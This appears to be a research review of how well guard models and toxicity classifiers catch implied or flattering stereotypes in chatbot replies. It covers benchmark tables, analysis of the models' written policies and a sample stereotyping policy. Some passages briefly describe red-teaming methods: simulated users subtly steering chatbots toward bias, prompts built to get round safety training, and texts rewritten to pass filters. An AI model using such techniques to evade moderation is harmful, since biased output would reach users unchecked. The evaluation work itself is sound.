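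The individual mistakes are more informative. In one post, a Black pupil misses the bin with a paper ball and his teacher calls him a disgrace to his race. The annotators recognised the stereotype that Black people are good at basketball, but the model produced "black people are trash", possibly because the post contained the word "trash". It did best when the stereotype shared words with the post, which rarely happens when the stereotype is only implied. The models tested were versions of GPT and GPT-2, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

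### From offence labels to missed harm

The case against relying on an offensiveness classifier can be set out in four steps:

1. An implied stereotype can harm people whom nobody has insulted.
2. Offensiveness labels record how readers react to a text.
3. Readers often don't object to a stereotype that is polite or flattering.
4. A classifier trained on those labels can therefore predict them accurately and still miss the harm.

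The conclusion follows if the other three statements are true. Suppose 40 of 1,000 replies imply a stereotype and the labellers mark 10 of those 40 as offensive. A classifier that reproduces the labels perfectly will score 100% in testing but miss the other 30.

The claim about labels is the safest, because Perspective's scores were designed to predict readers' opinions. The experiments with flattering articles and maths ability support the claim that readers often don't object. But 44% of Kay and colleagues' readers did see bias in the flattering article when asked, so labellers will notice some cases. Who the labellers are also matters. According to the University of Washington's *negative effects of positive stereotypes*, Asian Americans react badly when white Americans tell them that Asians are good at maths. Only 4% of the annotators for Social Bias Frames were Asian, so that reaction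 would seldom have affected the labels.

### Do implied stereotypes do harm?

The claim that an implied stereotype can harm people needs the most defence. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues defend it on moral grounds in *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020). They reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many never explained who was harmed or how. Some researchers justified their work by supposing that stereotypes would later distort decisions such as CV screening, but didn't measure whether they did. Thirty papers cited the unfair distribution of resources or opportunities as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

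Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to treat demeaning portrayals as harmful in their own right. They argue that language helps keep some groups below others by spreading beliefs about them and making their lower position seem justified. This is a persuasive reason to take stereotypes seriously before anyone can trace a specific loss, such as a lost job, to one. But keeping a group down is also an effect, so a sceptic can fairly ask for evidence that a particular kind of text has that effect. Corvi and colleagues avoid that demand by holding that a text reinforces a harmful hierarchy at the moment a system produces it, which makes the harm true almost by definition.

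Experimental results are mixed. In *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) showed 600 people a page of image search results containing errors. Some saw pictures of women in which the software had wrongly detected an oven. Others saw the same error on pictures of men, or a neutral error such as a bowl. The researchers then measured beliefs and attitudes about women and had the participants label and caption images. They had expected the stereotyped errors to make a difference, but found no significant effect.

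Wang and colleagues did find that the errors bothered people. In a separate experiment with 100 participants, women rated stereotyped errors about one point more personally harmful than neutral errors on a scale from 0 to 9, while men's ratings did not differ significantly. In a larger follow-up, men were more upset by errors that broke a stereotype, such as lipstick detected on a man. The researchers suggest that this may partly reflect anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people, and they conclude that a company shouldn't try to prevent every kind of upset equally.

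These results support the argument less than they might seem to. Feeling upset, the harm that Wang and colleagues found, is close to being offended, so a survey of women could have picked it up. Offence labels would miss harmful changes in what people believe or do, but the experiment found no such changes.

Other studies have found changes in belief. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024), participants looked at six AI-generated images and then answered a question. Those who saw the standard images gave more biased answers to three of the four questions than people who saw no images. Images from a model adjusted to be more inclusive reduced bias on all four. Labelling the images as an artist's work instead of AI output made no significant difference.

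Evidence about text from chatbots is thinner. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), members of stereotyped groups tried to get discriminatory replies from language models. Afterwards they were much more distressed and thought others valued their group somewhat less. The study had no comparison group and, judging by its published statistics, only about 20 participants. They were also looking for discrimination, unlike someone who receives a friendly reply about nursing.

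*The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* (2024) suggests that chatbots could cause stereotype threat, in which people who are reminded of a stereotype about their group act differently or perform worse. It acknowledges that researchers still need to test this with chatbot text. Attempts to repeat the classic experiments on stereotype threat have had mixed results, so it would be unwise to assume that chatbots cause it.

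Some evidence comes from workplaces. Song and Chang (2025), in *The Impact of Benevolent Sexism on Women's Career Growth*, surveyed 410 women employees in China three times and linked benevolent sexism to slower career growth, through lower self-esteem and greater exhaustion. A survey can't rule out other causes, and a colleague or manager has more power over someone's career than a chatbot. New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) described a broader review by Alexander Czopp, Aaron Kay and Sapna Cheryan, which found that positive stereotypes have some benefits but mostly harm relations between people and between groups.

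Implied stereotypes can probably do harm. It is much less clear how much harm a single polite chatbot reply does, because none of these experiments measured that.

### Objections

One objection to labelling implied stereotypes is that readers disagree about what a text implies, so the labels would be arbitrary. In one post from Sap and colleagues' data, the writer is bothered by all-female casts but has "literally never noticed" the hundreds of films with no women. The annotators wrote that the post implied women can't act or play leading roles, but it could just as easily be a joke about people who complain about all-female casts. Wang and colleagues found similar disagreement when they asked which of 80 everyday objects were stereotypically linked to men or women. More than half of the participants agreed on only 13 objects, and even people who linked cats with women gave different reasons,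 such as "cat lady" and "women are called kitten".

But readers disagree about offensiveness too. Sap and colleagues' annotators agreed on whether a post was offensive 76% of the time and on the exact group it targeted 80% of the time. They report no such figure for the implied statements, so we can't tell from their data how much more annotators disagreed about those. Disagreement is a good reason to be cautious about ambiguous posts, but it is little reason to ignore case B, where the claim about women is written out.

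Another objection is that some generalisations about groups are accurate. Most nurses are women, and osteoporosis is more common in women than in men. A chatbot that couldn't mention the osteoporosis difference would give women worse medical advice. Corvi and colleagues' definition helps because it counts a generalisation as a stereotype only if it also treats the trait as a mark of being a real member of the group. People sometimes think a woman who dislikes caring for others is less of a woman, but they don't think that of a woman with strong bones.

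An accurate average can still mislead when a chatbot applies it to one person. Knowing that most nurses are women hardly helps predict whether a particular daughter would enjoy nursing. *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* codes the sentence "Rajeev will fix it, he's an excellent electrical engineer" as neutral in tone. The same words are fair praise if Rajeev is an excellent engineer, but a guess based on a stereotype if the writer knows only his name.

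The harm of one mild sentence may also be tiny. Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with that, but they can't rule out a small effect. With about 200 people in each condition, an experiment has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations and will usually miss a much smaller one. A popular chatbot might give similar advice to millions of people, so an effect too small to detect this way could still add up. The effect could also fade by the next morning. Nobody has measured the effect on one reader, so multiplying it by a large audience doesn't help much. Wang and colleagues think long-term studies would be more suitable.

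The most practical worry is that a filter for implications would suppress honest discussion. A good answer to "Why are most nurses women?" has to mention beliefs about women and caring, so a strict filter might well block it. Taken literally, the findings of the maths experiments would even justify blocking "girls are as good as boys at maths", which most people would find absurd.

One partial solution is to rewrite replies instead of blocking them, as PLLuM's Guard can. Case B could become "Nursing could be a wonderful choice for your daughter if she likes biology and looking after people." The parent loses nothing useful, and a false alarm only changes the wording slightly. Rewriting won't work when the question is about the disputed generalisation itself. If a student asks whether men and women differ on average in their interest in engineering, and why, removing the generalisation also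 removes the answer. The deployer would have to decide which claims about men and women its chatbot may make, and an offensiveness label doesn't help with that decision.

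## How often stereotyping replies pass the classifiers

How often classifiers miss stereotypes depends heavily on the test. Most researchers test them on ready-made sentences or social media posts, because few people have labelled real chatbot replies for stereotypes.

### Scores on hate and on stereotypes

In one of the broadest comparisons, *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could find biased text in the huge collections that developers train on. They combined twelve English data sets, totaling 46,781 texts, which included hateful posts, stereotypes and sentences that link a gender with a job. About 70% of the texts were biased. Each model had to decide whether a text was biased and, if so, against what kind of group.

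Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 with their own written policy on bias and, for each text, the ten most similar labelled examples, which is more help than most deployers would give it. They gave the same help to Llama 3.1 70B, a large general-purpose model. They also trained DeBERTa, a much smaller model, on part of the collection. The table shows F1 out of 100 on ten of the data sets.

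| Data set | Contents | Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 70B | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Hateful, offensive and ordinary posts | 90 | 92 | 91 |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written statements about minorities | 84 | 82 | 83 |
| ImplicitHate | Posts that express hate indirectly | 81 | 99 | 99 |
| Social Bias Frames | Offensive posts and jokes about groups | 80 | 98 | 100 |
| RedditBias | Reddit comments about groups | 67 | 80 | 85 |
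| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotyping sentences | 50 | 95 | 97 |
| StereoSet | Short texts that fit or reverse a stereotype | 36 | 76 | 77 |
| BBQ | Short stories with a conclusion about one character | 17 | 74 | 95 |
| BEC-Pro | Sentences that pair a gender with a job | 0 | 92 | 100 |
| WinoQueer | Stereotypes about LGBTQ people | 92 | 100 | 100 |

Llama Guard matched the other two models on HateXplain and slightly beat them on ToxiGen, the collection that Surana and colleagues used in their replication. It did far worse on most of the stereotype sets. Its F1 of 0 on BEC-Pro means it caught no biased sentences. It did almost as badly on WinoBias and Winogender, which also link genders with jobs but aren't in the table. WinoQueer is an exception, possibly because many stereotypes about LGBTQ people are openly hostile.

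F1 scores from different data sets aren't directly comparable. CrowS-Pairs, as used here, contains only biased sentences, so false alarms are impossible and precision is always 100%. Recall, the share of biased sentences caught, then equals F1 ÷ (2 − F1). Llama Guard's F1 of 0.50 therefore means that it caught about 34% of the sentences. ImplicitHate and the Social Bias Frames posts also contain only biased texts, and by the same formula Llama Guard missed about a third of each, despite F1 scores of 0.81 and 0.80.

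### Fewer misses, more false alarms

Across the whole collection, the models made very different mistakes.

| System | Biased texts missed | Unbiased texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, policy only | 44% | 18% |
| Llama Guard 3, policy and ten examples | 36% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, policy and ten examples | 5% | 56% |
| DeBERTa, trained on part of the collection | 5% | 23% |

The 70B model missed very few of the biased texts, but it flagged more than half of the unbiased ones. Many of those resemble biased texts, so it would probably flag a smaller share of everyday replies. Even so, a filter anywhere near that strict would be unacceptable to a bank. The model's overall F1 of 89 is a poor guide to this problem, because so much of the collection was biased that flagging every text would have scored about 82.

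The ten examples reduced Llama Guard's misses overall, but they also widened the gap between the kinds of bias it detected best and worst from 51 to 76 percentage points. DeBERTa's gap was 21 points. Across the models, bias about nationality and physical appearance was consistently among the hardest to detect.

DeBERTa missed as little bias as the 70B model, with fewer than half the false alarms, and took about 0.1 seconds per text instead of 0.6. But its training and test texts came from the same twelve data sets, so it could have learned to recognise the data sets instead of the bias. Three of the sets contain only biased texts. A model that has learned the style of the jokes in Social Bias Frames, for example, can label them all correctly without detecting the bias in them.

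Template sentences allow another shortcut, because a model can learn which slots and words go with which label. Majumdar and colleagues removed 3,657 test texts that closely resembled training texts, but some sentences built on the same patterns may have remained. DeBERTa's perfect score on BEC-Pro makes this shortcut quite likely. A bank's chatbot replies look like none of the twelve data sets, so DeBERTa would probably miss far more than 5% of the stereotyping ones.

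### Should a filter have caught these sentences?

Some of Llama Guard's misses are hard to count as errors. The bias policy gives "The woman is cooking" as an example of a gender stereotype and "The woman is physically strong" as an example of a safe text, so a chatbot that followed it couldn't describe a woman making dinner. BEC-Pro, WinoBias and Winogender have the same weakness, since a sentence about one woman in a job that many women do makes no claim about women in general. Llama Guard's zero on BEC-Pro is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle case B, where the reply calls women "naturally suited to care work".

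BBQ has a different problem. It tests how chatbots answer questions, but Majumdar and colleagues combined each story and answer into a single text. In one text, a Sikh man is at a party to keep the guests safe, and a Muslim man has come to pick up drunk women. The text concludes that the Muslim man was likely to have harassed a woman, and its label is "biased". The story does play on a prejudice, but the conclusion follows from the facts given, so a classifier that let the text through arguably made no mistake.

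StereoSet's labels are also debatable. A text saying that a Hispanic professor came to the country illegally is labeled biased, while a version in which he is a legal citizen is labeled unbiased. As with the sentence about Rajeev the engineer, the first text is a stereotype only if the writer was guessing, and a filter can't tell that from the text.

CrowS-Pairs is more relevant to case B. One of its sentences claims that Black people typically don't feel scared, which generalises about a group without using a slur or threat. Llama Guard missed two thirds of these sentences, which is more worrying than its lower scores on BBQ and BEC-Pro.

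### Hate without slurs, in eleven languages

Some newer guard models are much better at detecting hate that contains no slurs, at least in English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tests five systems in eleven languages: a list of offensive keywords, an open toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard, a guard model trained for seventeen languages.

For each language, the researchers took about 140 hateful statements without slurs, profanity or explicit insults from HateCheck and its multilingual version, along with several hundred harmless texts that resemble hate, such as replies that quote a hateful remark to reject it. They compared the systems by AUC, the ranking measure that Dixon and colleagues used for identity words, where guessing scores 0.5. The keyword list and the native speakers who had labelled the texts gave only yes-or-no answers, so the researchers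 scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful texts flagged and the share of harmless texts passed. This equals AUC when there are only two answers.

| English results | Hateful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged | AUC or balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 60.7% | 52.7% | 0.43 |
| Toxicity classifier | 42.1% | 51.8% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 15.0% | 41.3% | 0.73 |
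| Qwen3Guard 8B | 8.6% | 26.2% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard | 0.7% | 60.7% | 0.87 |
| Native speakers | – | – | 0.99 |

The toxicity classifier was barely better than guessing at telling hateful texts from harmless ones, with an AUC of 0.52. Changing its threshold can't help much, because any increase in the share of hateful texts it catches comes with a similar increase in the share of harmless texts it flags. PolyGuard missed almost no hateful texts but flagged most of the harmless ones. The larger Qwen3Guard had the best balance of the five, although it still flagged about a quarter of the harmless texts.

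In 51 of the 55 pairs of system and language, the system did reliably worse than the native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the standard was easy to match because the native speakers had called 55% of the harmless texts hateful. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch. The English standard was unusually hard to match because HateCheck kept only texts on which most annotators agreed. Without English, the systems still did reliably worse in 46 of the remaining 50 pairs.

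Larger guard models improved detection much more in some languages than in others. Averaged over nine of the languages, AUC was 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard and 0.81 for both larger models. In Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, no guard model scored above 0.59. The larger Qwen3Guard missed 63% of the hateful Arabic texts and 77% of the Hindi ones. It also flagged fewer harmless texts in Hindi than in any other language, so a deployer that checked only false alarms might think the model worked best in Hindi.

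Two of the paper's authors, Gabriel Sabadin and Nicola Harding, co-founded Tuteliq, a company that develops tools for detecting harmful behaviour online, and the third, Sarah Kingston, advises it. The paper argues that filters should judge what a message does instead of which words it contains, and some of Tuteliq's tools take that approach. The authors disclosed this interest, tested no Tuteliq product, and released their code and results, so others can check the figures.

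The test has other limits. The hateful texts in each language followed only about 20 sentence patterns, so 140 texts provide less evidence than 140 independently written ones would. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so some of the systems may have trained on it. The three guard models also judged the texts as user requests to a chatbot, which is a different task from moderating hate speech.

The bigger limit is that these texts still demean a group on purpose, only without the usual vocabulary. A friendly reply that steers a daughter towards nursing is much less hostile, so a guard model could score well on HateCheck and still fail to flag it.

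### Labels for real replies

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) provides some direct evidence. It examines whether compressing a model to save memory makes its replies more biased. The researchers used Llama Guard 3 to judge the replies. To check how far they could trust it, they had a graduate student label 400 replies without seeing its verdicts. They then compared the labels with the verdicts of Llama Guard and the larger Qwen3Guard. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

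| Guard model | Biased replies caught, of 122 | Biased replies missed | Other replies flagged, of 278 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 82 | 40 (33%) | 36 (13%) |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63 | 59 (48%) | 5 (2%) |

Qwen3Guard missed 9% of the hateful English texts from HateCheck but 48% of the biased replies here. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the labels and instructions differed, but one would expect such a gap if chatbots usually express bias more gently than the texts in hate-speech tests do.

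Llama Guard's miss rate varied widely with the type of prompt. It missed 16 of 28 biased answers to a set of "why" questions, which can easily take a stereotype for granted. In conversations designed to bring out stereotypes, it missed only 4 of 28 and raised no false alarms. It also missed 13 of 29 biased replies in conversations designed to bring out toxicity, so it wasn't consistently better at catching toxic replies than stereotyping ones.

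In the worked example with a million replies, the filter caught 35% of implied stereotypes at its middle threshold. Llama Guard's result on CrowS-Pairs is very close to that, and both guard models did better on these real replies. However, the choice of replies probably inflates their results, especially Llama Guard's. Half of the 400 replies came from pairs in which Llama Guard had flagged one and passed the other, so it had flagged at least 100. In everyday use it would flag a smaller share of replies and miss a larger share of the biased ones. The labels are also one person's opinion, and the replies came from models with at most 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

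### Ordinary questions about a stereotype

People seldom ask a chatbot for a stereotype outright, and a biased reply may come only after several questions. In *DyMT-ESB*, Hida, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) simulated such conversations with six chatbots. They started from 240 stereotypes, 40 each about age, appearance, disability, gender, race and religion. For each one, the language model GPT-4o mini played the user. They instructed it to steer the conversation towards the stereotype without stating it openly, and it wrote each question in response to the chatbot's last answer. GPT-4o mini also judged the replies, marking as biased any that stated, justified or reinforced the stereotype.

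When the researchers asked the chatbots about the stereotypes directly in a single question, 2% to 13% of replies were biased, depending on the chatbot. In five-turn conversations where the simulated user had fairly neutral instructions, 9% to 16% of conversations contained at least one biased reply. When the researchers instructed the simulated user to bring out bias as subtly as possible, 15% to 26% did. Continuing the conversations to ten turns added 8 to 11 percentage points, so a deployer that tests its chatbot only on short exchanges will miss some biased replies.

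Hida and colleagues then ran the ShieldGemma filter on every question and reply, and counted a conversation as stopped once either scored at least 0.5. For comparison, they did the same with FairMT-Bench, an older set of scripted conversations in which users feed the chatbot biased misinformation or keep pushing back when it refuses. They charted the results for each turn but didn't give exact shares. ShieldGemma had stopped most of the scripted conversations by the fifth turn. It stopped fewer of the conversations with ordinary questions, and some of the replies it let through were biased.

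Users' messages, rather than the chatbots' replies, may have triggered much of the blocking in the scripted conversations. ShieldGemma gave users' messages average scores of 0.54 and 0.65 in the two most hostile types of script, but only 0.13 to 0.15 in the new conversations. With the misinformation scripts, the chatbot Qwen3 gave a biased reply in 89% of conversations, yet its replies had an average score of only 0.09. A filter like this may work well when the user is rude but miss many biased replies when both sides are polite.

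The table shows results for the subtler instructions over five turns. The Qwen3Guard column appears to count conversations in which Qwen3Guard marked at least one reply as unsafe or controversial.

| Chatbot | Conversations with a biased reply, according to GPT-4o mini | Flagged by Qwen3Guard | Average ShieldGemma score for replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 5.0% | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.1% | 10.0% | 0.05 |
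| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 20.4% | 0.10 |
| Phi-4 | 16.3% | 6.7% | 0.06 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 15.0% | 15.4% | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.5% | 20.4% | 0.08 |

At most one reply in five can have reached ShieldGemma's threshold of 0.5 when the average score was 0.10, and at most one in ten when it was 0.05. At least 80% of the replies therefore passed, though most of them were harmless and should have passed. Qwen3Guard flagged about as many Olmo 3 conversations as GPT-4o mini did, but not necessarily the same ones.

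These results depend on GPT-4o mini's bias labels, which were sometimes very broad. In one conversation, the simulated user asked whether it was valid to feel that children are more trouble than they are worth. The chatbot agreed that it was, mentioned money and stress, and added that many parents find the rewards worth the difficulties. GPT-4o mini marked this as biased, and so did most of the human checkers. In another conversation, GPT-4o mini marked as biased a reply that criticised beauty standards as narrow and said people who don't meet them are often overlooked. A filter that blocked either reply would be a nuisance, so some decisions to pass "biased" replies are better counted as correct.

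Three of the researchers labelled 125 replies themselves to check the judge, GPT-4o mini. Their majority verdict matched the judge's 79% of the time, but since most replies were unbiased, much of that agreement could have been chance. Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.31. Hida and colleagues prefer a measure that copes better when one label is much rarer than the other, and it came to 0.70. On either measure, the exact percentages in the table deserve little weight. The finding that some biased replies pass a filter is more secure, because it holds even if only a few of the judge's verdicts are right.

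### Posts as a substitute for replies

Much of this evidence comes from human posts or invented sentences, and filters may do better or worse on text written by a chatbot. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, compared how well filters detect hate speech in chatbot and human text. Perspective had an F1 of 0.93 on texts written by GPT-3.5, 0.61 on texts by GPT-4 and 0.48 on human posts. OpenAI's current moderation model had F1 scores of 0.94, 0.66 and 0.52 on the same three groups.

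These high scores are weak evidence that tests on posts are too pessimistic about chatbot filters. About 72% of the GPT-3.5 texts were hateful, compared with 30% of the GPT-4 texts, and F1 tends to be higher when hateful texts are more common. The hateful texts also came mostly from prompts designed to get round the models' safety training. Such prompts tend to produce obvious hate, so the scores are of little use for judging how well the classifiers handle a chatbot's polite replies.

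### The latest guard models

Recent tests of guard models tend to cover safety in general. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models on prompts, reasoning and final answers. Llama Guard 4 and Llama Guard 3 had considerably higher precision than recall, meaning they missed unsafe texts more often than they flagged safe ones. ShieldGemma more often flagged safe texts. Yet it missed half of the harmful texts in Hu's test, described earlier, so a guard model's strictness can vary with the collection of texts used to test it.

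In *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (2025), researchers gave Llama Guard 4 logic puzzles in neutral, stereotypical and anti-stereotypical versions, together with a language model's solutions. In each setting it flagged at most two of 504, all for defamation in puzzles about health conditions. The researchers conclude that guard models fail to capture implicit bias. That is true of these puzzles, but the solutions make no claims about groups, so a filter had little to flag.

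*SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) used language models to rewrite openly hateful posts as calm, reasonable-sounding arguments with the same target and conclusion. A typical text says that groups that increase crime harm the community and that a certain group has increased crime in the town, leaving the reader to conclude that the group should go. The benchmark contains 4,745 such texts about 28 groups. Hate-speech classifiers, general-purpose models and guard models all detected these less often than the openly hateful versions.

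Part of that drop arose because, when building the benchmark, Su and colleagues kept only wording that passed a safety filter, so the texts were bound to be difficult for similar filters. They also found that detection improved significantly when they showed the models the unstated steps of the argument. This suggests the models can often recognise a hostile conclusion once it is stated but don't reliably infer it.

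## Whether a classifier that reads a written policy does better

Some guard models may let stereotypes through partly because their written policies hardly mention them. Retraining a classifier takes thousands of new labels, but a developer can rewrite a policy in an afternoon, so a better policy looks like an easy fix.

### From labels to definitions

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier is never given the policy behind its labels. If a company decides that flattering stereotypes now count as violations, it has to relabel its examples and retrain the classifier.

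*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early classifier that reads a written policy. Each prompt contains a list of categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot, the conversation, and the required output format. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and lists any categories the text violates. The probability of the first word serves as a score, so a deployer can still set a threshold.

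To make Llama Guard follow the list of unsafe categories it is given, the researchers altered some of its training examples. They deleted the category that a text violated from the list and changed the text's label from unsafe to safe. A model that had only memorised what unsafe text looks like would get those examples wrong. Llama Guard also receives the user's question when it judges a reply, so it may catch a reply that goes along with a prejudiced premise.

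According to *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), ShieldGemma receives a text and a written policy and is asked whether the text violates the policy. Its score comes from how likely it is to answer "Yes" instead of "No".

### What the published categories cover

The table compares the categories closest to racist and sexist content.

| Guard model | Category | Main wording | Mentions stereotypes? |
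|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | Violence & Hate | Statements that "advocate discrimination, contain slurs, or voice hateful sentiments" | No |
| Llama Guard 3 | Hate | Replies that "demean or dehumanize people" because of personal characteristics | No |
| Llama Guard 4, optional description | Hate | Hateful content, and content that "perpetuates negative stereotypes" | Yes, negative ones |
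| ShieldGemma | Hate speech | Content "targeting identity or protected attributes", or dehumanising or vilifying people | No |
| Qwen3Guard | Unethical acts | A list that includes "bias, discrimination, stereotype, injustice, hate speech" | Yes |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | Social bias | Prejudice, "often stemming from stereotypes", that unfairly favours or disfavours groups | Yes, as a source of prejudice |
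| OpenAI moderation endpoint | Hate | Content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" based on race, gender and similar traits | No |

Llama Guard 4 is the hardest to classify because two companies can both run it with Meta's own wording and have different policies. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, a hosted copy of the model's documentation, opens its definition of hate with the same words as Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, compared 17 sets of safety categories in August 2026 and treated the two versions as identical. But Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives developers two other options, a short list that contains only the word "Hate" and a full description that adds the sentence on negative stereotypes.

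Even the fuller wording may not cover case B, the reply that calls women "naturally suited to care work", because the parent could easily take it as a compliment. ShieldGemma's wording fits case B even less well. *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes a model for four types of harm (hate speech, harassment, dangerous content and sexually explicit content). Chance and Chang note that the model's hate policy permits positive references to a protected group, so a model that followed this policy could reasonably allow case B.

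The definition of social bias in *Granite Guardian* (2024) suits flattering stereotypes better because it covers unfair favour as well as disfavour. IBM also keeps social bias separate from abusive language. Clark's *LLM content moderation example with Granite Guardian* lists one risk for social bias in version 3.2 and another for hate speech, abuse and profanity.

The policy in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) names stereotypes in a long list of unethical acts, alongside discrimination and injustice, but doesn't define them. Qwen3Guard still missed almost half of the replies that the graduate student had labelled as biased, so naming stereotypes in a policy doesn't ensure that the classifier detects them.

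OpenAI's definition is more precise about who can be a target. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* classifies hateful content about an unprotected group, such as chess players, as harassment rather than hate. It has no category for polite generalisations about women. According to OpenAI's moderation guide, deployers can now request the scores together with the chatbot's reply, but their software still has to check the scores before showing the reply to the user.

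Some other category lists do cover stereotypes. Egal and Taskin's audit includes KORA, a child-safety benchmark with a category for replies that "reinforce, normalize, or legitimize social prejudice or unequal treatment". That category fits case B well. WildGuard, another guard model, has a category called "Social Stereotypes & Discrimination", but Egal and Taskin found no published definition for it.

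### gpt-oss-safeguard, step by step

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two guard models that developers can download and run themselves. One has about 120 billion parameters and the other about 20 billion. Developers don't have to accept a built-in list of forbidden content.

The developer first writes a policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends including instructions, definitions, criteria for what violates the policy and what doesn't, and short borderline examples. It suggests a length of 400 to 600 tokens, although the model can handle about 10,000. It advises against words like "usually" and recommends sending ambiguous cases to a person.

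The developer's software then sends the policy and the text to the model. The model writes out its reasoning as it compares the text with the rules, with effort set to low, medium or high. It gives a verdict in the format the policy specifies, such as a single digit or a label with the rule number and a short justification. The deployer's software decides whether to block the reply. To change the policy, the developer edits the text and runs the model again.

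Human judgments still shape how the model reads a policy. OpenAI developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. A developer can replace the written rules, but the model will still interpret the new ones the way it learned to in training.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives results for three tests.

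| Model | Every policy judged correctly (internal test) | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 0.829 | 0.793 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 0.828 | 0.813 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| gpt-oss-120b, the model it was built from | 32.5% | 0.804 | 0.767 |

The first column understates how well the models did, because each text came with several policies and a model scored only if it got all of them right. With five policies, a model with an independent 86% chance of getting each one right would score about 47%. The comparison with gpt-oss-120b is more useful because it suggests that training on policies helps. The smaller safeguard model did about as well as the larger one on the two public sets, which helps deployers with limited budgets.

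None of these tests measures how well the models detect stereotypes. The report includes results on BBQ, the set of short stories about social groups, but OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard there as a chatbot answering questions. The larger model's accuracy of 93% to 95% doesn't show that it can spot a stereotype in another chatbot's answer.

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, although its report gives no figures for that comparison. OpenAI also says the model is slow and needs a lot of computing power. In some recent launches, the company used up to 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning.

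OpenAI runs Safety Reasoner on fewer texts by using small, fast classifiers first and sending it only the texts they flag. These classifiers can miss many implied stereotypes. In the invented example with a million replies, even the strictest filter flagged only 1,100 of the 2,000 implied stereotypes. A perfect policy reader after that filter would clear all the false alarms, which is a large benefit, but it would never receive the other 900 stereotypes.

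OpenAI also sometimes runs the check while the user is already reading the reply. This avoids a delay, but the user may read a stereotype before the check finishes.

### A sample policy on stereotyping

The policy below follows OpenAI's four parts. Rule 5 adapts a labelling rule from *BeaverTails* (2023), a collection of labelled questions and answers. Under that rule, a reply to a prejudiced question is unsafe unless it rebuts, opposes or discourages the prejudice.

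| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Judge the text in the context of its conversation. Answer "allow", "block" or "review" and give the rule number. Check rules 1 to 3 first. If no rule applies, allow the text. If two rules conflict and you cannot decide between them, answer "review". |
| Definition | A stereotype is a claim or assumption that people have a trait, talent or proper role because they belong to a group, such as a race, sex or religion. It can be flattering. |
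| Allow | 1. The text repeats a stereotype in order to reject or examine it. |
| | 2. The text mentions a group, or a person's membership of it, without attaching a trait. |
| | 3. The text gives an accurate average for a group and doesn't present it as fixed by nature. |
| Block | 4. The text states or endorses a stereotype. |
| | 5. The text answers a question that assumes a stereotype and leaves the assumption unchallenged. |
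| | 6. The text guesses one person's interests or abilities from their group. |
| Examples | "Most nurses are women." Allow, rule 3. "Girls are naturally tidy." Block, rule 4. |

Rule 6 covers only interests and abilities so that a chatbot can still tell a woman about her risk of osteoporosis. A working policy would need more examples, but this one is enough to test on the four single-text cases.

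| Case | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A, the insult with a slur | Allow | No rule applies |
| B, women and care work | Block | Rule 4, and rule 6 for the daughter |
| C, the gay man who has moved to Leeds | Allow | Rule 2 |
| D, the rejected claim about immigrants | Allow | Rule 1 |

The insult in case A expresses contempt for one man without clearly making a claim about gay men, so allowing it is defensible, even though it looks absurd. Another careful reader could argue that "stupid" next to the slur attributes stupidity to the whole group, so rule 4 applies. The disagreement wouldn't matter much in practice, since a deployer would run this policy alongside an ordinary abuse filter.

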